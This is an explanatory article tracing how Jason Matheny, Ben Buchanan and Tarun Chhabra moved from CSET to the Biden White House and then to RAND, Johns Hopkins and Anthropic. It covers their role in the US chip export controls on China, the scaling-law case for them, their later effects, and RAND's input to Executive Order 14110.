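# Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra: from think tanks to the Biden White House, and then to RAND, Johns Hopkins and Anthropic

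## Before 2021: IARPA, Georgetown and the case for computing power

Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra are specialists in technology and national security who helped write the Biden administration's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) and advanced computer chips. All three had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. After the White House, Matheny went to run the research institute RAND, Buchanan joined Johns Hopkins University, and Chhabra joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

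| | Jason Matheny | Ben Buchanan | Tarun Chhabra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before CSET | IARPA from 2009; its director 2015–2018 | Georgetown teacher and author on cybersecurity | Speechwriter to the secretary of defense; NSC director of strategic planning; project director at the Brookings Institution |
| CSET, from January 2019 | Founding director | Faculty fellow, then director of the CyberAI project | Senior fellow |
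| Biden White House, 2021 to January 2025 | Senior NSC and OSTP posts, March 2021 to June 2022 | Several posts from 2021; special adviser on AI in the later years | Deputy assistant to the president; NSC coordinator for technology and national security |
| Afterwards | President and chief executive of RAND, from July 2022 | Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (there by late 2025) | Head of national security policy at Anthropic; visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution (both by early 2026) |

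IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, pays universities and companies to do research for the US intelligence agencies. The National Security Council (NSC) is the White House staff that coordinates foreign and security policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the White House's science office. RAND is a nonprofit that works largely for the US government and runs several federally funded research centres. CSET studies how new technologies, especially AI, affect national and international security, and briefs policymakers on its findings.

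### Matheny, extinction and IARPA

Matheny came to security from public health. RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022), a profile marking his arrival there, traces the change to his time on an HIV prevention programme in India. While he was there, news broke that scientists had synthesised the polio virus in a test tube. Some of his colleagues had spent decades eradicating smallpox, and now it seemed that someone might one day rebuild it in a basement. He read what he could find on biotechnology and risk, and wrote to Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Marshall invited him to meet in Washington.

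Matheny also researched existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, a paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Matheny (2007) argued that several events could extinguish humanity this century. Each may be very improbable, but preventing one could still have a high expected value because the loss would include everyone who would otherwise have lived later. As an example, he estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing asteroid impacts large enough to cause extinction. He guessed that cost-effectiveness analysts had neglected the subject perhaps because extinction seems impossible or inevitable, or because the philosophical problems look insuperable. Sandberg, Matheny and Ćirković (2008) returned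 to the subject in *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to coincide with the first test of the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would create a black hole.

The argument rests on multiplying the reduction in the probability of extinction by the number of lives at stake. Matheny told RAND's interviewer in 2022 that he hoped to be remembered for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". That is one chance in ten billion, which comes to less than one life when multiplied by the eight billion or so people then alive, but ten thousand lives when multiplied by, say, a hundred trillion future people. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on people who do not exist yet, and a reader who gives them little weight, or who distrusts estimates of tiny probabilities, can reject it without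 disputing anything about asteroids.

Matheny joined IARPA in 2009 and became its director in August 2015, as IEEE Spectrum's *IARPA's New Director Wants You to Surprise Him* records. The agency gives programme managers a budget and a good deal of freedom. They set rival teams to work on one problem, measure them all the same way, and stop paying the teams that fall behind. To win approval a manager answers a standard list, the Heilmeier questions, which cover what the programme is for, what is new in it, what it will cost and how anyone will know whether it worked. Matheny thought the list neglected what an adversary would do next. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023) he described the questions that IARPA added under him:

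- How long would a rival power need to turn the technology into a weapon once it learned of it? How long would a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources need?
- If the technology leaked, would the United States regret having developed it?
- How might foreign intelligence services misread the programme?
- Can defences come first, or at least at the same time?
- Can the design make the thing harder to steal, copy or mass-produce?
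- Which independent critics could test the answers?

Matheny thought planners should assume at least a 10 per cent chance that any given classified technology will be stolen, because people who work behind guards and air gaps come to trust them too much. While still director of IARPA, he had put the test more bluntly in The Cipher Brief's *Getting the Intelligence Edge with High Risk, High Payoff Research*: if the technology could not stay secret for ever, "would you regret having invented it?"

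AI was then one of the three fields that most concerned Matheny, along with biotechnology and cyber technology, according to Eaves (2017), who interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In the Cipher Brief interview, he spent by far the most time on biology. He judged the country about five years behind where it needed to be in biosecurity, and his short list of concerns also included nuclear war, autonomous systems and cyberattacks on infrastructure.

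Matheny also pushed forecasting at IARPA. Researchers had to predict real events before they happened, and the agency scored their predictions, partly to expose vendors who used slides to argue that they could have foreseen the attacks of September 11. Averaging many people's judgements worked well because individual errors tend to cancel out, and averaging the judgements of people with good records worked better still. Matheny said the work had doubled the accuracy of some geopolitical forecasts. He also acknowledged that IARPA's attempts to forecast financial events could not beat the markets, and he called the hope that they might "hubris on my part".

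By the end of his time there, AI policy took up more of his work. The biography *Dr. Jason Matheny*, from the think tank CNAS, says he co-led the national plan for AI research that the White House released in 2016 and sat on its Select Committee on AI from 2018. That year Congress also appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body it had just created. He was also known among effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The programme of their EA Global conference in August 2016 lists him as a speaker. That connection is relevant to who paid for his next venture.

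### A think tank and its funder

Georgetown opened CSET in January 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025), a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation's staff wrote on the grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, that governments would face more and more decisions about AI and that good advice could change how those decisions turned out. They liked Matheny's standing with defence and intelligence officials, and believed that he broadly shared their interest in doing as much good as possible at the least cost. His founding team included Buchanan and Helen Toner, a former analyst at the foundation.

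The foundation's staff also warned that the centre's advice might be premature on so speculative a subject, and that drawing attention to AI might bring on regulation too early. They agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, that security officials think too much about technological superiority. Being ahead does nothing to prevent accidents, and single-minded pursuit of a lead could make accidents and arms races more likely. This view is in tension with the case Buchanan made at CSET eighteen months later for keeping a lead over China, though the two are compatible if the lead allows time for caution.

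Sources differ on how much the foundation gave CSET in total. The Washington Examiner, in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), reported $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's pages list $55 million in January 2019, $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years in August 2021, for a total of $101.92 million. In a statement on its new grant agreement, CSET described the August 2021 grant as a $42 million increase and put total funding at more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. The newspaper probably reached $97 million by adding the $55 million and $42 million figures and missing the $8 million grant. The awards were commitments spread over several years, so CSET had not received all the money by 2021.

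The foundation warned on the founding grant page that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in March 2021, and the award followed in August. By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports, and former staff were working at the NSC and OSTP.

Open Philanthropy was CSET's main funder, but the Hewlett Foundation supported its CyberAI project, which began in January 2020 under Buchanan's direction. CSET put Hewlett's contribution at $5 million over five years, including a renewal in 2022. Hewlett lists the project's subjects as the ways AI might change cybersecurity, the weaknesses of AI systems, and competition between states in both fields. These subjects suited Buchanan, whose first book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, had appeared in 2017.

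Chhabra had written speeches for the secretary of defense, planned strategy at the NSC, directed the Project on International Order and Strategy at Brookings and worked at CSET, according to *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution*, a biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He returned to the NSC in 2021.

### Why compute

Buchanan dates his own conviction to between 2018 and 2020. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he said the strongest technical signal was a paper on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how AI models improve as they get larger. He credited the paper to Dario Amodei and the team that later founded Anthropic. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research at OpenAI, with guidance from Amodei.

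Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models of different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), on amounts of text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, or word fragments. They scored each model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The loss fell along a smooth curve as any one of three things grew, so long as the other two did not hold it back: the number of parameters, the amount of data, and the compute, meaning the computing power used in training. For compute, used as efficiently as possible, the curve is

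L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C the compute and C₀ a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. The gains are small and expensive. Their value to a planner lay in their regularity, since the same curve fitted across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

Kaplan and colleagues also wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They calculated that as a developer's compute budget (C) grows, the best model size rises as C^0.73 and the data needed only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model more than five times as large on a little under twice as much text.

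In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the paper. GPT-3 could write passages that readers struggled to tell from human prose. Buchanan took this as further evidence that large investments in compute produced more capable AI.

He explained the parts of AI to officials in CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, which summarizes the field in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The triad does not rank computing power, algorithms and data. He ranked them in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, which *Foreign Affairs* published in the summer of 2020 and the magazine Al Majalla also carried.

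Buchanan observed that policymakers focused on data, which they liked to compare to oil, and on algorithms, two areas where China did well, but treated compute as a dull commodity. Yet by OpenAI's count, the compute behind the leading AI projects had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. He argued that GPT-3's data and algorithm would have been useless without a training run equal to 3,640 quadrillion calculations a second for a whole day.

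The next part of the argument concerned who makes chips and the tools for producing them. Few firms could compete, because a new chip factory cost more than $20 billion and some of its tools cost more than $100 million each. American companies dominated chip-design software. The leading factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, while Japan, the Netherlands and the United States together held more than 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment. After decades of trying to catch up, China still imported 84 per cent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of those produced there.

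Unlike data or algorithms, compute passes through a few places where a friendly government can stop it. Buchanan wanted to use export controls, rules that require a government licence, often refused, to sell listed goods abroad. The Trump administration had set a small precedent in 2018, when it pressed the Netherlands into blocking the sale of a single $150 million machine to China. Buchanan also wanted more money for the American and allied chip industries, and affordable compute for university researchers, few of whom could have paid to train GPT-3.

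He acknowledged that cutting China off from Western chips might, in the long run, help its own chip industry by removing the competition. So he thought limits on chipmaking equipment were the most promising option, since China was less likely to manage to build the equipment itself. He warned that the time to act was probably running out.

In 2020, market shares and China's import bill, which anyone could check, supported the claim that compute was the easiest of the three ingredients to control. The claim that compute mattered most for progress had weaker support. The 300,000-fold figure measures the increase in compute that developers used, and is little evidence of how much their systems improved as a result. GPT-3 had more data and a larger network as well as more compute, so its performance could not show which of the three mattered most. The argument that the other ingredients are useless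 without compute applies equally to data.

The scaling laws, which the article never mentions, were better evidence because they measured the effect of each ingredient separately. But Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theory of why the curves held, and so could not easily tell when to trust them. They also did not know whether a lower loss would keep improving performance at useful tasks. Their equations contradicted each other at large scale, so the trend had to break at or before 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten (one petaflop-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day). GPT-3 used 3,640, which was already within that margin. A bet in mid-2020 on another decade of returns to compute therefore assumed that the trend would continue past the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected it to fail.

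Besides the technical forecast, the argument relied on a forecast that denying China chips would slow Chinese AI more than it would spur Chinese chipmaking. That was a judgement about industrial policy, which no training run could settle. Buchanan later told ChinaTalk that the hypotheses he took into the White House in 2021 were ones he "believed were sound but couldn't prove to anyone".

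## 2021 and 2022: the White House team and the chip export controls

Matheny joined the White House in March 2021 as both the NSC's coordinator for technology and national security and OSTP's deputy director for national security. Chhabra was the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and Buchanan was a director there. Matheny left in June 2022. Chhabra later became coordinator and, according to his Aspen Security Forum biography, led the development of US policy on export controls and the related diplomacy.

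A small group pushed for controls on chips. In his ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan named Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan, Teddy Collins and himself. Khan had studied the chip supply chain at CSET. Buchanan said Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gave them "a lot of rope" while Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine took up most people's attention. Other officials were less patient, and one told him in a meeting that the professor had worked out the theory, "but what we're doing here is practice." Buchanan found the process slow but thought some of the caution was fair, since the plan would cut China off from an important technology and hurt Nvidia, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

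Matheny asked how many other technologies had a similar weak point. The team eventually took a comparable approach to biology equipment, but Buchanan came to think nothing else offered as much leverage as chips.

### A professor on loan

Buchanan worked in the White House on loan from Georgetown under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. This 1970 law lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and some nonprofits, which typically keep paying them. Documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, which the Washington Examiner published in April 2026, show that Matheny used the law to bring in Buchanan to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

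The newspaper reported that some people saw a conflict of interest. Both men came from CSET, whose main funder was Moskovitz's foundation. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, about when the two men entered government. Buchanan then helped restrict chip sales to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had made a broader version of this accusation in letters to federal agencies in 2024. He wrote that AI fellows hired under the Act might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people."

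Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied" with the law and the ethics rules, and that he took direction only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

The timing supports Buchanan, who had argued in print for chip controls in the summer of 2020, before Anthropic existed. The reimbursements also mean that taxpayers rather than a donor ultimately paid for his time in the White House, and the newspaper reported no evidence that a donor gave him instructions. But a single foundation had paid for most of the institution where he and Matheny worked before entering government, which gave the foundation's preferred experts a better chance of being heard. That is a reasonable worry about how Washington gets its advice, even if nobody broke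 a rule.

### The rules of October 2022

In a September 2022 speech, Sullivan announced the aim for advanced chips: "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." The older approach had been to stay a couple of generations ahead. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a September 2025 interview, Chhabra said that the older approach became popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no great rival planning to fight it. He thought China's military plans made that approach out of date.

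On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, published the controls. An AI chip needed a licence for China if it crossed two thresholds at once:

- a processing score of 4,800, which is the number of operations the chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on;
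- a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score was 312 times 16, or 4,992. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The newer H100 was well above both thresholds.

American law does not normally apply to a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and sells to a Chinese customer. BIS applied the controls to such chips through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American software or machines, so a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by ordering an equally powerful chip from Taiwan.

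BIS also restricted the sale of American equipment to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the calculating, the threshold was roughly the 14 to 16 nanometre generation, which the leading factories had reached in the mid-2010s. American citizens and residents needed a licence to give these factories any help. But BIS did not use the foreign direct product rule to ban Dutch and Japanese machines across China. The administration instead negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose own restrictions took effect only in 2023. Buchanan had considered equipment the most promising target in 2020, but the equipment controls had the larger gap.

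The administration's public case for the controls relied heavily on weapons. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that officials had talked about nuclear weapons and code-breaking, that this was all true, and that the controls made sense even for someone who did not expect very powerful AI. Chhabra was franker, telling ChinaTalk that the development of language models had been "a big focus" but that weapons modelling was "the easiest thing for people to understand." He added that weapons designers do use such chips, though not on a scale that export controls would really affect.

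The two accounts are not quite consistent. Chhabra's interviewer guessed that at most one or two per cent of the chips went to nuclear modelling and similar work. If that is about right, China could supply its weapons laboratories from old stock or through smugglers, and the weapons argument cannot justify a ban on the whole country. The stronger reason was the team's forecast that AI would keep improving with more compute and matter a great deal to military power. Chhabra accepted that the ban would harm ordinary commercial users, but said that the more transformative policymakers expect AI to be, the more of that risk they should take.

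### Loopholes and corrections

Nvidia soon designed chips for the Chinese market that stayed below the thresholds. The A800 had the processing power of the A100, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. Slower links matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. But engineers can work around much of the delay, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

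BIS revised the rules twice under Biden:

| Rule | Main change | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for chips with a processing score of 4,800 and links of 600 gigabytes a second | The A800 and H800, with full processing power and slower links |
| October 2023 | Link speed dropped as a test; smaller chips added if they packed enough processing into their area | The H20, with much less processing power but fast memory |
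| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory added, along with more equipment and more Chinese companies | Memory and equipment that Chinese companies had already bought |

The 2023 rule covered the A800 and H800 because it applied regardless of link speed. It also introduced performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area, to stop companies from combining many small chips that each fell below the main threshold. A looser set of restrictions began at a processing score of 2,400 for most chips, just above the 2,368 of Nvidia's H20.

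High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Without it, a fast AI processor is idle much of the time. Chinese companies could order this memory freely for more than two years after the first controls.

Buchanan regrets these delays. He told ChinaTalk that if he could do it again, he would have used performance density in 2022 and restricted high-bandwidth memory earlier. He also raised the option of a blanket ban on chipmaking equipment through the foreign direct product rule. He said that his own view had always been "maximalist" but that Sullivan had to balance other concerns.

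Chhabra went further in December 2025, when he submitted written testimony on behalf of Anthropic to a Senate subcommittee. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) wrote that the Biden administration had not taken action that was "decisive or rapid enough" to maintain and extend America's lead. He had led the policy he was criticising. Both men therefore fault the speed and reach of the controls, but neither doubts the idea itself. Their hindsight gives little support to critics who think the idea was mistaken, but it isn't independent evidence that the idea was right.

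### Testing the policy

The slow start gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. Buchanan's interviewer cited a chart showing that exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began. Chhabra told the Senate that the administration's work with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had not gone far enough or fast enough to prevent this. Stockpiled machines undermine the controls for longer than stockpiled chips, because a factory can use them to make new chips for years.

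Enforcement was another weakness. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best argument against the controls, which he never heard at the time, was that the government was not capable of enforcing them. BIS was "chronically underfunded", and Chinese companies could buy through subsidiaries. Sometimes BIS listed one of a company's factories and left out another across the street. Buchanan thinks the government could have built the capacity it needed, but in 2022 the controls had to rely on BIS as it was.

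The most serious objection to the controls is that they gave China a reason to build its own chip industry, a danger Buchanan had acknowledged in 2020. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that China had already decided to build one when the first Trump administration acted against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. He said China's pattern across industries was to "buy it until you can make it" and then push out the foreign supplier. On this view, the United States could not stop China from making its own chips and could only decide how many to sell it in the meantime. Chhabra argued that if China had chips as well as talent and energy, the result would be "a much tighter race".

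The reply is hard to refute because nobody can observe that alternative history. But its two parts can be checked separately: whether Chinese chipmaking remained far behind, and whether the shortage of chips held back Chinese AI.

#### Chips: a wide gap

On chipmaking, the evidence of late 2026 favours the people who designed the controls. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, estimated that Nvidia would produce about 25 times as much total compute as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. In a longer study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI found that Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory was 73 times as large as Huawei's in 2026. The group expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to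 grow from nearly three times to nine times over the same period, because Huawei has to rely on older manufacturing processes.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, looked at a single site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They worked in four steps:

1. They bought satellite images and identified four buildings with enough cooling equipment to house AI chips.
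2. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that the buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
3. They used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were inside. For the three buildings already running, they arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
4. They converted these into H100-equivalents, counting a 910C as 0.76 of an H100.

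The total came to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

The 2022 controls are only part of what has held back China's chip industry. Chinese factories struggle to make the most advanced chips in quantity partly because they cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Netherlands blocked those sales after pressure from the first Trump administration. Software has been another obstacle. Epoch AI found that the programming tools for Chinese chips were unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

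#### Models: a narrow gap

The gap between the models is much smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese. For each one, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model had first reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leader, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the model a month earlier, so the result depends partly on the date of the comparison.

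Other measures show a somewhat wider gap. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity. An earlier comparison on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, covered 17 benchmarks and put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so three months is probably near the low end. Raschka also noted that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

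The lag is only a matter of months, despite a 25-fold gap in chip production, partly because Chinese developers do not depend on Huawei alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarised reporting by The Information that they also used Nvidia chips, which they bought from smugglers or rented in data centres outside China. Moonshot rented most of the Nvidia chips it used, and the rented chips were vital to training Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The controls restricted where companies could ship chips, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Malaysia or Indonesia. The success of Kimi K3 therefore shows how easily Chinese companies could get around the controls, but it is weak evidence about whether they could manage without American chips.

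Chinese developers also used distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. This lets them benefit from a rival's spending on compute without matching it. According to Parekh, DeepSeek researchers estimated in October 2026 that the American lead could grow from between three and six months to nine if American companies completely stopped others from distilling their models. Anthropic and OpenAI had begun policing distillation much more aggressively in September.

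The scaling laws explain some of the rest. According to the curve that Kaplan's team fitted in 2020, a developer with a fourteenth of its rival's compute should expect its model's loss to be only about 14 per cent higher. Benchmarks also score one model at a time, and a country needs far more compute to run many experiments at once and serve hundreds of millions of users than to train one strong model. A compute shortage may therefore harm research and deployment more than it lowers benchmark scores.

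Buchanan told ChinaTalk that even the best defence of the policy was that "it buys us time." Measured by released models, it had bought the United States only months by the end of 2026. Chhabra may still be right that the race would have been closer without the controls, but the gap was so small that a closer race would have meant China catching up or going ahead.

### Which controls still stand

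The core of the 2022 policy remains in place. The Trump administration rescinded most of a later measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days in January 2025. That rule set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the formal rescission came only in November 2026 and kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The Examiner confused the 2022 controls with the AI Diffusion Rule when it reported that the administration had "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports".

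Trump did loosen one part of the controls. In January 2026 his administration began to consider licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than any Biden had allowed. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) had already warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Sales probably fell well short of three million. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave no reason. Parekh noted that Beijing had been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips.

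In November 2026 the administration also restricted remote access to advanced chips, through a rule that the Treasury and the NSC wrote and BIS (2026) announced. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide significant compute to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

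## 2022 to January 2025: RAND, the executive order and Buchanan's work as AI adviser

Matheny took over RAND in July 2022. The institute had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*. It ran three research centres for the Defense Department and one for the Department of Homeland Security. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months after he arrived, and in the spring of 2023 two Senate panels asked for his advice on AI.

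### Matheny's advice to the Senate

In his March 2023 testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny told the homeland security committee that the United States was unprepared for AI that could help people make new cyber weapons, spread disinformation on a large scale or design biological weapons. He warned that pathogens designed with AI could be much more destructive than natural ones.

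Matheny explained the cyber danger under questioning at a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing, recorded in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He said language models were already writing software as well as prose. If they kept improving, many more people, with much less skill, might be able to carry out attacks that only governments could manage at the time. The same tools would also help defenders, and he said he did not know which side would gain more.

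He thought AI was unusually hard for security agencies to monitor. Private companies were developing it, largely outside the government's security rules, and they employed most of the people able to assess it. It was also advancing faster than agencies could change. And it lacked the usual signs that distinguish dangerous work from harmless work, because a data centre looks much the same whatever its owner is training.

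In March Matheny asked senators only to consider a regulatory framework, along with rules for tracking where AI hardware goes and what its owners use it for. By 19 April he was calling for "a licensing regime", according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2023). He wanted the government to be able to stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability, and to require security guarantees before anyone deployed them.

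Matheny worried most about the theft of AI models. He thought that if someone used AI to develop a cyber weapon or bioweapon, the model would most likely be one stolen from the United States or built with American technology. In his written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he proposed that the Defense Department use its contracts to require cloud companies to check who their customers were before letting them train large models, and to require AI developers to protect their models from theft. He also wanted research into chips with built-in controls that would prevent anyone from training a large model without safeguards.

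Hundreds of researchers and executives had just signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Senator Mike Rounds asked whether other countries would join one. Matheny said a verifiable pause would be "close to impossible" to negotiate. He wanted democracies to keep their lead, and thought good safety rules would help them win allies. But that lead would not last long if rivals could steal the models, and he also said the best argument for a pause was that American AI companies needed to fix their own cybersecurity.

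### From proposal to executive order

In his April testimony Matheny also proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Companies would have to report computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 bit operations, and trained models with more than 100 billion parameters.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the same law to impose reporting duties. It required the Commerce Department to set the thresholds and provided interim figures.

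Matheny's figures are in bit operations and the order's are in ordinary operations. To compare them, we treat one calculation on 16-bit numbers as 16 bit operations, as the chip controls of October 2022 did. Sixteen bits was the usual length for training large models at the time. 10^27 bit operations is therefore 10^27 / 16, or about 6 × 10^25, ordinary operations. For clusters, we assume Nvidia H100s, which each perform about 990 trillion operations on 16-bit numbers a second, so a thousand of them perform about 10^18 a second.

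| What companies would report | Matheny, April 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | About 6 × 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Training run using mainly biological sequence data | No separate threshold | 10^23 operations |
| Computing cluster | 1,000 chips, or about 10^18 operations a second | 10^20 operations a second in one data centre, or about 100,000 H100s |
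| Size of model | 100 billion parameters | No reporting threshold |

The two training thresholds are close. The order's is 1.6 times as high as Matheny's for a company training with 16-bit numbers, but would be slightly lower for one using 8-bit numbers. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. Reaching Matheny's threshold would have taken about 200 times as much compute, and reaching the order's about 320 times as much.

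The order's reporting threshold for clusters was about a hundred times higher than Matheny's. A thousand H100s running at full theoretical speed would take two years to reach Matheny's training threshold, so his cluster threshold would have required reports from many owners who were nowhere near training a frontier model. Under the order, a company could train a reportable model on a cluster too small to report, so the government would learn about the model but not necessarily about the cluster. Training such a model on 10,000 H100s would take about four months at full speed, and longer in practice.

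Matheny's limit on model size was also stricter. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would have exceeded it in 2020. The order mentions "at least tens of billions of parameters" only in defining the kind of model it covers.

The order went further than his proposal in other ways. Companies had to give the government the results of their safety tests, including any on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain. They also had to describe how they protected a model's weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological data was a thousand times lower than the general one.

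But section 4.2 did not let the government stop a company from training or releasing a model, so the order fell well short of the licensing regime Matheny wanted. Matheny also wanted to restrict the free release of powerful models, but Biden ordered only a public consultation and a report on the subject. Unlike Matheny's plan for cloud companies, the order's plan covered all American providers, with or without defence contracts, but only their foreign customers.

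### How much of the order came from RAND

RAND's help with the order became controversial in December 2023, when Politico reported on it. Senator Cruz, the senior Republican on the commerce committee, expanded on the criticism in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the following September.

According to Cruz, Matheny said days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that RAND staff did more, supplying "substantial" written drafts and working especially on section 4. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made in testimony six weeks before Biden signed it (Alstott 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*).

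Cruz connected this work to RAND's donors. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, a grant page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, says that Matheny could spend the money at his discretion. He used it for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a further $10.5 million in October, the month of the order, which Matheny divided among the same two initiatives, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China.

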